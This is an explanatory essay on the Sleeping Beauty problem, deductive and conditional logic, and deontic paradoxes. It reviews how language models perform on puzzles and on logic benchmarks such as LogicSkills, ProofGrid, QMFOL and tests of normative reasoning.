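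Beauty's credence can be judged by its accuracy instead of by money, but the result depends on how errors are combined. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks which credence Beauty should adopt if she wants her beliefs to be as close to the truth as possible. A simple measure of error is the squared distance between her credence in heads and the truth, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If we add up the errors at all 150 awakenings, a Beauty who always says 1/3 has a total of 33.3 and one who always says 1/2 has 37.5, which favours the thirder. If we instead average the two errors in each tails run, so that every run counts once, the totals are 27.8 for 1/3 and 25 for 1/2, which favours the halfer.

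Schwarz does give an argument for averaging. Suppose that tonight, while Fred is asleep, a machine will destroy his body and rebuild it on a moon. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a second copy on another moon. If we add up errors, Fred should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, anyone unsure whether the universe constantly splits people into copies should grow steadily more confident that it does, without any new evidence. Schwarz finds that implausible, and so adopts averaging and Lewis's numbers.

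But Schwarz also thinks thirders are right that the evidence Beauty has when she wakes, taken by itself, supports heads to degree 1/3. On this view, the two camps are answering different questions. Halfers are answering how someone who will lose information should plan her beliefs, and thirders are answering what her present evidence supports. Schwarz thinks it unlikely that, after more than twenty years, one side has simply miscalculated.

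### Which assumptions lead to which answer

Jessi Cisewski and four other statisticians and philosophers argued in 2016 that the conflicting answers come from different modelling assumptions, and that ordinary conditional probability is enough to show this.

One assumption that matters is how much one awakening differs from another. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes she notices one of *n* equally likely details, such as the colour of a researcher's shirt, and that Tuesday's detail doesn't depend on Monday's. Suppose too that she treats her evidence as "I notice this detail at least once during the experiment". After heads, the chance of that is 1/*n*. After tails she has two opportunities, and the chance is 2/*n* − 1/*n*². Her credence in heads is therefore

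(1/*n*) ÷ (1/*n* + 2/*n* − 1/*n*²) = 1 ÷ (3 − 1/*n*).

With *n* = 1, when the awakenings are alike, this is 1/2. With two possible details it is 0.4, and with a thousand it is almost exactly 1/3. Real awakenings differ in countless small ways, which would make the thirder's answer nearly right for any actual person. But in the puzzle Beauty cannot tell the awakenings apart, and a halfer can insist on that. It is also unclear whether her evidence should be "I notice a yellow shirt at least once" or "I notice a yellow shirt today". The first wording leaves out the self-locating part, as the Halfer Rule does in Conitzer's example, where that rule gave the strange answer about two coins.

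*Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) makes a similar point with probability spaces, which list the possible outcomes and assign each a probability. Some of these spaces fit the halfer's answer and others the thirder's, so choosing one for Beauty requires some other basis. The paper recommends the thirder's space for Beauty, because of her memory loss, and says the halfer's gives the right credences for the experimenters.

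The physicist Berry Groisman thinks the question is ambiguous. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) explains that, on his view, it could ask how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads, or how confident she should be that this is a heads-awakening. His answers are 1/2 to the first and 1/3 to the second. This doesn't quite settle the dispute, because when Beauty wakes, she is certain that this is a heads-awakening if and only if the coin landed heads. If she gave the two statements different credences at the same moment, she would violate the axioms of probability. Groisman can still say, correctly, that the two numbers describe different sampling procedures, but that leaves open which one gives her credence.

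Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, tries to avoid relying on intuitions about particular cases. He builds general rules for updating beliefs, including those expressed with words like "today", checks them on uncontroversial stories, and then applies them to Beauty. His two-step argument considers her beliefs at three times: Sunday night, Monday morning, and Monday night, after the researchers have told her the day.

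- **From Monday morning to Monday night.** Beauty learns that it is Monday. Heads guarantees that it is Monday, so her new credence in heads is her old credence in heads divided by her old credence in Monday. She wasn't certain it was Monday, so the division makes the number bigger. Her credence in heads must rise.
- **From Sunday night to Monday night.** At both times she knows exactly what day it is, so she can replace "today" with the name of the day, and everything she believes can be put without it. Stated that way, she has learned nothing new, so her credence in heads must be the same at both times.

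If Beauty's credence in heads rises during Monday and ends where it was on Sunday, it must have been lower on Monday morning, which for a fair coin means below 1/2. This argument doesn't need Elga's first equality, but without that equality it doesn't show that her credence was exactly 1/3. For example, if she thought there was a 90% chance that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.

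Lewisian halfers have to reject the second step, and double halfers have to reject the first. Titelbaum answers Bostrom by adding "someone has told me today that it is Monday" to the formal model and showing that the result stays the same. The argument is useful because anyone can check that the two steps together rule out 1/2. But a halfer who doubts the conclusion can still doubt the updating rules, which Titelbaum supports by showing that they give sensible answers in simpler stories. This is the reflective equilibrium that Goodman described, and it leaves room to weigh the cases differently.

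### Beauty's dream

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, January 2026) presents an argument meant to use only principles that followers of Lewis accept. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early each morning, before the time when the researchers might wake her. She knows she is dreaming and can reason perfectly well, but she doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

While she is dreaming there are four possibilities, because she dreams on Tuesday even after heads. Call the extra one H2. She has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads is still 1/2. H1 and H2 share that half, and she can't rule out H2, so her credence in H1 is less than 1/2. Then the researchers wake her, which eliminates H2. Call her dreaming credence in H1 *x*. Her credence in heads is now

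*x* ÷ (*x* + 1/2),

and this is below 1/2 whenever *x* is. If she thinks the two days equally likely while dreaming, and independent of the coin, then *x* is 1/4 and the result is 1/3.

A Lewisian halfer could object that Beauty can never discover that H2 is true, since she would be asleep, so she shouldn't treat waking up as ordinary evidence against it. Ackermans replies with a case in which you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin out of your sight, and will kill you within five seconds if it landed heads and today isn't 1 June. Five seconds pass and you are alive. You could never have observed the alternative here either, but surely you should now be fairly confident that the coin landed tails. If all thirty days were equally likely, your credence in heads should be 1/31.

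Elga's statement of the puzzle doesn't rule out dreams, and Ackermans knows of only one author who calls Beauty's sleep dreamless, which weakens another possible objection, that the original Beauty doesn't dream. It is also hard to see why a dream with no information about the coin should change what she ought to believe about it. Ackermans also shows that Schwarz's averaging rule gives 1/2 if Beauty updates directly from Sunday and 1/3 if she updates first on the dream, so the rule is inconsistent in this case.

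The argument makes Lewis's position much harder to defend. As Ackermans says, it doesn't refute double halfers, because they already reject the ordinary updating rule for self-locating evidence. The dispute continues. In March 2026, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defended the halfer position, and in October 2026, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* gave new arguments for 1/3, including one based on an outsider who may or may not meet Beauty.

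### What language models answer

In early 2026 a blogger asked seven language models for their "personal" answers to the puzzle and how confident they were, as a percentage. Four of the models were American (OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). All seven were thirders. They also agreed with one another on Newcomb's problem, a disputed puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted, but tended to be less confident about it.

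The test was informal, as the blogger acknowledged. The word "personal" may have affected the answers, though other wordings gave similar ones. Two of the language models ran in the blogger's own accounts, which may have stored preferences, but a repeat without an account gave about the same results. The confidence figures varied more. When ChatGPT answered again, it sometimes gave the higher figure to the other puzzle.

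A few answers from each language model can't show how consistently it favours 1/3. If each of the seven gave that answer only 90% of the time, they would still be unanimous in nearly half of all such surveys (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The seven models also learned from much the same text, so their answers are not independent evidence.

Training text is the simplest explanation of the agreement. Ackermans counts most published positions as thirder, and more professional philosophers lean towards 1/3 than 1/2. A language model that repeated the most common conclusion would therefore answer 1/3. It would probably repeat the argument about 100 runs too, since it is short and appears in nearly every discussion of the puzzle.

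Human raters could also have had some influence during training, but few can have judged answers to this particular puzzle. A general preference among raters for clear, definite answers might explain high confidence better than it explains the choice of 1/3 over 1/2.

The language models may also have worked through the arguments and found the thirder's better. Someone who did this carefully might well agree, since both halfer positions have serious problems. In the survey, Claude sometimes switched to the double-halfer view, with 55% confidence, after it had read a series of posts defending that view and the blogger had led it through the reasoning. It may have been responding sensibly to new arguments or merely deferring to a persistent user. Answers to the original puzzle can't distinguish reciting from reasoning, because both can lead to 1/3.

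### Altering the puzzle to separate reasoning from recitation

A better test is to change a famous puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. Suppose instead that the host has forgotten where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal nothing. The contestant has picked the prize a third of the time, and the host then always reveals nothing. The prize is elsewhere two-thirds of the time, and the host then reveals nothing in half the cases, which is also a third of all games. These two outcomes are equally likely, so switching wins half the time. Someone who still answers "switch, two in three" has recognized the original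 puzzle but missed the change.

Older language models were weak even on unaltered puzzles. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 46 questions on puzzles and paradoxes in probability and statistics. The models' first answers were right 52% to 61% of the time, compared with 39% for guessing. When asked to think again, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral often changed their answers, and their accuracy fell. Pawitan and Holmes had told the models to be brief and give no explanation, which probably lowered the scores, and they left four questions out of the scoring because those had no definite answer.

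Also in 2024, another group of researchers tested language models on a simple question: if Alice has some number of brothers and sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is a sister too. Most of the models did badly, and their success rates varied sharply when only the numbers in the question changed. The puzzle doesn't involve probability, but this variation suggests that the models were not using a general method. Language models have improved enormously since then, so these results are out of date.

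Sleeping Beauty suits this kind of test because small changes to the story produce questions that thirders and both kinds of halfer answer the same way.

| Change to the story | Credence in heads on waking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers give no drug, and Beauty remembers no earlier awakening | 1/2 | It must be Monday, and they wake her on Monday either way |
| The researchers give no drug, and Beauty remembers an earlier awakening | 0 | Only tails leads to a second awakening |
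| The researchers wake her only if the coin lands tails | 0 | She would be asleep after heads |
| The researchers wake her on both days, however the coin lands | 1/2 | Heads and tails lead to the same awakenings |
| The drug works as usual, but a calendar on the wall says Tuesday | 0 | After heads she sleeps through Tuesday |

Lewisian halfers can accept the first row. They say Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, but they say this about someone who woke up unsure of the day. In this row she never loses track of the day, so they have no reason to move her credence from 1/2.

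A language model that answers 1/3 in any of these cases is probably repeating a memorized answer. A good test would ask each question many times and would also retell each one, including the original puzzle, without a sleeping princess, for example with a night guard who has amnesia, because the name Sleeping Beauty alone may prompt the famous answer. If a model answers 1/3 for Beauty and 1/2 for the guard to the same puzzle, it has no consistent answer to the problem.

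Researchers can also test whether a language model applies its own position consistently, without assuming that the position is right. If they wake Beauty nine times after tails instead of twice, a thirder should answer 1/10, because on that view there are now ten equally likely situations. A halfer should still answer 1/2. A model that answers 1/3 to both versions is wrong on either view. A model whose answers to both versions fit the same position has shown that it can follow the details of the story and the consequences of a view, which is evidence of reasoning. This doesn't show that it has good grounds for holding that view.

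## Tests of deductive logic

Deductive logic should be the easiest part of philosophy to test, because a program can often decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But language models may have memorized textbook exercises, and people who write new ones make mistakes. Several recent benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) avoid both problems by generating their questions and computing the answers with a program.

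### How a benchmark makes its own answer key

For *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) wrote a generator that produces each formula together with a matching English sentence, so nobody has to translate one into the other. The formulas belong to a part of first-order logic that uses only two variables and has no sign for identity. A program can decide every question of validity in this part, which is impossible for full first-order logic. Two variables are still enough to express Pettigrew's version of Aquinas's argument, which needs one for things and one for times.

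For each problem, a generator picks three to five consistent premises, a conclusion that follows from them, and five similar conclusions that don't. A program called Z3 checks whether an argument is valid by searching for a countermodel. If there is none, the argument is valid.

Every sentence also has a version in nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, so that "A human chased a donkey" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove". Knowing about donkeys is no help with the second version. The following small problem uses some of the benchmark's sentence patterns:

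- Premise 1: Every rath galumphed over a borogove.
- Premise 2: Bungo is a rath.
- Conclusion A: Bungo galumphed over a borogove.
- Conclusion B: There is a borogove that every rath galumphed over.

To symbolize it, let R*x* mean that *x* is a rath, B*x* that *x* is a borogove, and G*xy* that *x* galumphed over *y*. Let *b* stand for Bungo. Then:

- Premise 1: ∀x(Rx → ∃y(By ∧ Gxy))
- Premise 2: Rb
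- Conclusion A: ∃y(By ∧ Gby)
- Conclusion B: ∃y(By ∧ ∀x(Rx → Gxy))

Conclusion A has a short proof. Premise 1 holds for everything, including Bungo, so Rb → ∃y(By ∧ Gby). Premise 2 is Rb, so conclusion A follows.

Conclusion B has a countermodel with three things, 0, 1 and 2. The raths are 0 and 1, the borogoves are 1 and 2, and Bungo is 0. Nothing in the premises prevents a rath from being a borogove. In this model, 0 galumphed over 1, 1 galumphed over 2, and there was no other galumphing. Each rath galumphed over a borogove, but they did not galumph over the same one. Inferring B makes the same mistake as Aquinas's step from "each thing is absent at some time" to "there is a time when everything is absent".

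### Translating, judging and refuting

Rabern and colleagues score the three skills separately, with 600 sentences to translate, 600 validity questions and 300 invalid arguments that need a countermodel. Z3 accepts any translation logically equivalent to the original formula and any countermodel that works, so a language model doesn't have to match one expected answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the English versions for the first two skills.

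| Language model | Judging validity | Translating | Building countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 72 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 76 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 85 | 89 |
| o3 | 99 | 94 | 99 |

The last two are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The model o3, released in 2025, scores close to the maximum on all three tasks. The other language models could usually pick out the valid conclusion from a list but often couldn't show why an invalid one was invalid. Most of their failed countermodels were properly written, and these typically failed because they made one of the premises false.

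The ten language models tested averaged 83.0% on validity in English and 84.4% with the nonsense vocabulary, so they were probably not judging conclusions by how plausible they sounded.

Rabern and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small language model, on 100,000 translations and 100,000 countermodels. Its score on translation rose from 8.3% to 95.7%, and on countermodels from zero to 22.7%. On validity it fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because the trained model often wrote long derivations without choosing an answer. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy was 38% before training and 35% after. This is only one model, and its training included no validity questions. Still, a logic student would use translation and countermodels to judge validity, and improving the model's scores on both didn't improve its score on validity.

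### Writing whole proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 language models on a benchmark called ProofGrid. Most of its problems are in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" between whole sentences. A truth table can show whether such an argument is valid, but ProofGrid mostly requires a proof, which a program checks line by line.

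Most of the proofs use natural deduction, a style of proof close to ordinary argument, in which one can suppose something temporarily, work out what follows, and then drop the supposition. For example, if supposing that the butler did it leads to a contradiction, one can conclude that he didn't. The table shows the percentage correct on five of the tasks.

| Task | Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o |
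|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short natural-deduction proofs | 400 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 15 |
| Checking proofs and locating any error | 300 | 96 | 84 | 93 | 2 |
| Writing proofs for hard problems | 300 | 72 | 53 | 44 | 1 |
| Writing short proofs from axioms | 200 | 71 | 39 | 14 | 2 |
| Writing longer proofs from axioms | 50 | 12 | 6 | 0 | not tested |

Models have essentially solved the first task, although their scores come from a lenient checker that repairs small slips such as a missing semicolon. Under strict checking, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% and GPT-5.2 84%. Repairing such slips is reasonable if the aim is to measure reasoning, but the checker is generous in also accepting steps that confuse the left and right halves of an "and" statement.

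The scores for checking are inflated because 247 of the 300 proofs are correct, so a language model that approved every proof would score 82%. On the 53 faulty proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the error 88% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 75% and GPT-5.2 64%.

The hard problems come from families that logicians already knew to be difficult. The best language models did very well when the proof was a chain of simple implications, and badly when the contradiction only appeared in the whole set of premises. One such family resembles a party where each guest reports whether they shook an odd or an even number of hands. Every handshake involves two people, so the number of guests who shook an odd number of hands must be even. If three guests report "odd", the reports can't all be true, even though any two of them could be. The actual problem consists of dozens of small formulas that don't mention guests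 or counting. In another family, where the contradiction depends on adding up totals, no language model solved even 40% of the problems.

In more than a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the hidden structure. It recognized that the formulas described a network whose points each need one of three colours, with different colours for connected points. It then found four points that were all connected to one another and built its proof around them. So abstract symbols don't fully prevent a language model from using what it has learned elsewhere. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that recovering the structure is itself difficult reasoning, which seems right, since the model had to work out which puzzle it was facing.

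The proofs from axioms use three formula patterns, one rule (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q) and no temporary assumptions. This makes even very simple statements awkward to prove. Of ten leading language models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 proved that A implies not-not-A. Logicians avoid writing proofs this way when they can, so these scores probably measure careful bookkeeping more than understanding of logic.

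### Steps that a language model rejects when it sees them alone

Many of the hard proofs failed because of elementary mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which could be true because of A16 alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took the failed proofs of nine leading language models, picked one bad inference from each proof that had one, and asked the same model whether the conclusion followed. Every model rejected all its own bad steps. The models also gave counterexamples, so they weren't just answering "no" to everything. On average, they rated the questions below 2 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5.

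The paper turns this into a measure called the epistemic stability index. Let *f* be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects when asked. Then

index = 1 − log(1 + 5*f*) ÷ log 6,

which is 1 if there are no such proofs and 0 if all of them are like this. GPT-5.2 had 58 such proofs out of 300, so *f* is 0.19 and the index is 0.62, the best of the nine. GPT-5 had 160, which gives 0.27.

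The chance that one of GPT-5.2's proofs conflicts with the model's own judgement is 19%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put it at nearly 40% because they misread their formula, in which a logarithm exaggerates small shares. The index also favours language models that give up, because an empty proof contains no bad steps. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.53 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.48, although o3 solved half as many of the problems and often returned nothing.

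Between 19% and 54% of the proofs by these nine models contained a step that the same model could identify as wrong. People who commit a fallacy in a proof usually haven't noticed that it is one, and would often defend it if asked. These models can recognize the error but don't reliably avoid it in the middle of a long proof. This suggests a simple remedy, having the same model recheck each step separately. That would be harder with a philosophical essay, because someone would first have to work out what the steps are.

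### Long chains and irrelevant premises

The third benchmark controls how hard each problem is. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, use monadic logic, which can describe a thing's properties ("is a mammal", "has webbed feet") but not relations between things. It can't express the problem about raths and borogoves above. Each problem gives a set of rules and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Three settings control the difficulty:

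- **Depth** is the number of rules in the basic chain, from 5 to 20.
- **Width** is the number of extra conditions and alternatives in those rules, also from 5 to 20.
- **Distractors** are up to 20 further rules that mention some of the same properties but don't affect the answer.

The benchmark has 2,880 problems, divided equally among the three answers. DeepSeek V3.2 translated the formulas into English sentences about food, animals, universities or mathematics, then translated the sentences back into formulas. The theorem prover Vampire checked that the answer hadn't changed, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the problems that passed. Because DeepSeek translated in both directions, the check could miss a misreading that occurred both times.

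Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0% and GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to high, scored 97.4%. Neither got much worse as the chains grew longer, so this kind of logic is close to solved for the best language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3%, largely because it answered "unknown" to 88% of the false conclusions. Distractors lowered the weaker models' scores most. Qwen3-32B fell from 77% with no distractors to 50% with twenty, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by less than one point.

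Developers have released stronger language models since the tests on these three benchmarks, so the low scores on ProofGrid's hardest tasks may be out of date.

### Disputed inferences with "if" and "might"

One of the mistakes in QMFOL is debatable. The premises included "every natural number is a multiple of 2", and the conclusion was that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2). DeepSeek V3.2 answered "true", reasoning that Mersenne numbers are odd and so couldn't exist if every number were even. The benchmark's correct answer was "unknown", because only logical form counts and no premise connects Mersenne numbers with multiples of 2. People disagree about whether similar inferences, such as "there is water in the cup, so there are H₂O molecules in it", are valid.

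LogicSkills translates English sentences with "if" using the material conditional, which makes "if P then Q" true whenever P is false or Q is true. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that almost all philosophers, linguists and logicians regard the material conditional as a poor account of the English word. If it were a correct account, "no student will fail if she studies hard" would imply that every student will study hard.

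Contraposition, the step from "if P then Q" to "if not Q then not P", is valid for the material conditional but seems to fail for some English conditionals. For example, it would let us infer "if it's raining hard, it's not raining" from "if it's raining, it's not raining hard". The language models that Holliday and colleagues tested mostly rejected contraposition, as people do. The models' answers would be wrong under an answer key based on the material conditional, which Holliday and colleagues criticize another 2024 benchmark for using. o3 scored 99% on validity in LogicSkills, so either few of the benchmark's questions depend on how the conditional is interpreted or o3 follows the textbook convention when a question looks like a logic exercise.

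Holliday and colleagues tested 29 language models on yes-or-no questions about single inferences, using 20 examples of each pattern and further versions with nonsense words. On patterns that nobody disputes, Llama 3.1 405B had the best score for direct answers, 89.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Almost all the models accepted the obviously fallacious inference from "the keys must be upstairs or downstairs" to "either the keys must be upstairs or they must be downstairs".

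They also tested a case that the philosopher Vann McGee raised in 1985 against modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. In their version, only three basketball teams can still win a tournament. The Lakers have a 70% chance, the Warriors 25% and the Celtics 5%.

1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.
2. The Warriors won't win.
3. So if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

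The first premise is certain, because there are only three teams. The second is 75% likely. But the conclusion seems improbable, because if the Lakers don't win, the Warriors probably will, and the Celtics' chance is only 5 ÷ (5 + 25), or about 17%. If a valid argument has two premises and one is certain, the conclusion must be at least as likely as the other. So either this argument is invalid, and modus ponens has an exception, or something is wrong with the calculation.

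Philosophers have defended modus ponens in several ways. If "if" is the material conditional, the conclusion is true whenever the Lakers or the Celtics win, which has a probability of 75%, so there is no counterexample. But that defence brings back the problem about raining hard. Another reply is that "if the Lakers don't win" changes its meaning. In the first premise we have supposed that the Warriors lose, and in the conclusion we haven't, so the argument isn't really an instance of modus ponens. A third reply is that valid arguments only need to preserve certainty, and someone who was certain that the Warriors had lost should also be certain of the conclusion.

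An answer key for this inference therefore has to take a position on what "if" means and what validity requires. Holliday and colleagues settled part of this question by asking whether the conclusion must be likely when the first premise is certain and the second is likely. They counted "no" as the correct answer. When asked for a direct answer, the language models that had done best on the other inferences all said yes. Working step by step helped a lot, but most of the best models still often said yes.

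The material conditional is a weak defence of those answers, because the models had mostly rejected contraposition, which the material conditional makes valid. The reply about certainty doesn't help either, because the question was about likelihood. Holliday and colleagues suggest a more convincing explanation, that the language models had learned modus ponens from simple cases and applied it too widely. These 2024 results are weak evidence about current language models. A fair test now would also include the question of how likely the Celtics are to win if the Lakers don't. A model that answers 17% and still answers that the conclusion must be likely has contradicted itself, whichever theory of "if" is correct.

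Inferences with "might" and "must" allow a similar check. One example is the argument from "Fido is inside or he must be in the garden" and "it's not the case that he must be in the garden" to "Fido is inside". Many people think the conclusion doesn't follow, because we may not know where he is, but it does follow on some theories of "must". If "he might not be in the garden" implies "it's not the case that he must be in the garden", anyone who accepts this argument also has to accept the version with "he might not be in the garden" as its second premise.

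Many of the language models, including several versions of GPT-4, accepted the implication and the original argument but rejected the new one. These answers are inconsistent on any theory of "must". When Holliday and colleagues put all three questions to the leading models in a single conversation, the answers were still often inconsistent, and the order of the questions affected how often.

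## Tests of reasoning about obligation and permission

"Must" can express an obligation as well as a conclusion about where Fido is. Deontic logic studies obligation and permission, and the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a field in work published in 1951. Most people reject some consequences of its best-known system, so an answer key is harder to write here than for the problems about raths and borogoves.

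### The standard system

Let O*p* mean that *p* is obligatory. Then *p* is forbidden when O¬*p*, and permitted, written P*p*, when ¬O¬*p*. It is optional when neither *p* nor ¬*p* is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out standard deontic logic, which adds three principles to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if":

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
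|---|---|---|
| Distribution | O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*) | If "if *p* then *q*" is obligatory and *p* is obligatory, so is *q* |
| No conflicts | O*p* → ¬O¬*p* | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
| Necessitation | If *p* is a theorem, so is O*p* | Logical truths are obligatory |

The third principle sounds odd, and few philosophers defend it for its own sake. It mostly keeps the mathematics simple.

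The usual way to understand the system is to imagine all the ways the world could go and pick out the acceptable ones, where everyone does everything they ought to. Then O*p* means that *p* is true in every acceptable world, and P*p* means that it is true in at least one. There is always at least one acceptable world, which is why obligations cannot conflict. The actual world need not be acceptable, so O*p* does not imply *p*.

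### Ross's letter and the choice of cake

In 1941 the legal philosopher Alf Ross described a problem with a short derivation. "If you post the letter, you post it or burn it" is a logical truth, so by necessitation it is obligatory. By distribution, "you ought to post the letter" then entails "you ought to post the letter or burn it". Most people reject this entailment because the second sentence suggests that burning the letter would be fine.

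A defender of the standard system can say that the second sentence is true but misleading. Someone who burns the letter meets the weaker obligation but breaks the stronger one, which is still in force. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) instead dismisses the paradox because nothing in the facts supports adding burning as an alternative. Other logicians accept people's reaction as correct and reject the principle that whatever follows from an obligation is itself obligatory.

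Permission has the opposite problem, known as the free-choice paradox. "You may have cake or fruit" seems to entail "you may have cake", but in the standard system it doesn't, since the only acceptable worlds might be ones where you have fruit. Adding a rule for this inference would let us derive "you may burn the house down" from "you may have cake", because the standard system already lets us infer "you may have cake or burn the house down". *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that the rule must be restricted or abandoned. Its restricted version yields a separate permission only for an option that is not already forbidden.

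### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a harder case in 1963, about what someone ought to do after violating an obligation. Let *g* mean that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and *t* that he tells them he is coming.

1. Jones ought to go. O*g*
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming. O(*g* → *t*)
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬*g* → O¬*t*
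4. Jones doesn't go. ¬*g*

This is a perfectly ordinary situation, but the standard system derives a contradiction from it:

5. O*g* → O*t* (from 2, by distribution)
6. O*t* (from 1 and 5)
7. ¬O¬*t* (from 6, by no conflicts)
8. O¬*t* (from 3 and 4)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The translation looks suspicious because it gives sentences 2 and 3 different forms, but if they are given the same form, one of them follows from another sentence in the list. In English, no sentence in the list follows from the others. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from sentence 1, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If sentence 2 becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from sentence 4, which makes its "if" part false.

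Dropping the rule that obligations cannot conflict removes the contradiction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that everything then becomes both obligatory and forbidden. In its example of a broken promise, the standard system also implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologize for not keeping it.

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O*p* with a two-place operator, O(*q* | *p*), for "if *p*, it ought to be that *q*". This is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. Suppose we rank Jones's options from best to worst:

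- he goes and tells them
- he goes without telling them
- he stays at home and says nothing
- he stays at home after telling them he is coming

In the best world he goes. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them. So all four sentences can be true together, and none follows from the others.

The drawback is that we can no longer infer "Jones ought not to tell them" from "if Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them" and "Jones doesn't go". In this system, he ought to tell them he is coming, because he does so in the best world. Many logicians allow the inference only when it is settled that Jones won't go, for example because the last bus has left. Some philosophers and most linguists also dislike treating O(*q* | *p*) as a single idiom whose meaning doesn't come from "if" and "ought". In the linguist Angelika Kratzer's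 influential alternative, "if" narrows down the worlds that "ought" is about, which leads to much the same inferences.

Allowing the step in every case is worse. James Forrester's 1984 example is "if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently". If Doe is going to kill her, though he could still refrain, it would follow that he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, so by the principle behind Ross's paradox it would also follow that he ought to kill her.

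### Language models on "must" and "may"

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on eleven patterns of inference about obligation and permission. Eight of the patterns have counterparts about knowledge, with "it is certain that" in place of "you must" and "it might be that" in place of "you may". For each pattern, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 20 examples that fit common sense, 20 that contradict it ("it is not obligatory to care for your children") and 20 in nonsense words, except that Ross's pattern had none that fit common sense. After corrections by hand, the test had 640 problems about obligation and permission and 480 about knowledge. In each problem, the model had to judge whether a conclusion follows.

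The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the answer key when they answered directly, with no worked examples. For the first two "or" patterns, it follows the paper's text and sample answers, because the column headings in the paper's full results appear to be switched.

| Inference | Answer key | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not obligatory, so permitted not to | Follows | 97% | 98% |
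| Permitted not to, so not obligatory | Follows | 100% | 98% |
| Not permitted, so obligatory not to | Follows | 72% | 85% |
| Obligatory, so permitted | Follows | 57% | 82% |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory | Follows | 100% | 100% |
| Not obligatory, so not permitted | Doesn't follow | 100% | 100% |
| Permitted not to, so obligatory not to | Doesn't follow | 100% | 70% |
| Permitted, so obligatory | Doesn't follow | 100% | 100% |
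| May do A or B, so may do A | Follows | 90% | 100% |
| May do A, so may do A or B | Doesn't follow | 57% | 0% |
| Must do A, so must do A or B | Doesn't follow | 40% | 10% |

GPT-4o often refused to infer that an obligatory act is permitted, but always accepted that an act that isn't permitted isn't obligatory. These inferences are equivalent, so Ozeki and colleagues call the answers inconsistent. The wording explains some of the refusals. One of the five phrases for permission was "you can choose to", and GPT-4o refused to go from "you must take care of your health" to "you can choose to take care of your health". That refusal is sensible, because "you can choose to" normally means that something is optional. But if the five phrases were used about equally often, this one alone can't explain a failure rate of 43%.

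GPT-4o scored 84% on obligation and 94% on knowledge, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 79% and 92%. Most of this gap comes from the three "or" patterns, which appear only in the problems about obligation. On the eight shared patterns, GPT-4o scored 91% on obligation and Llama 92%. Phi-4, a smaller model, still scored about nine points lower on obligation than on knowledge on those eight patterns.

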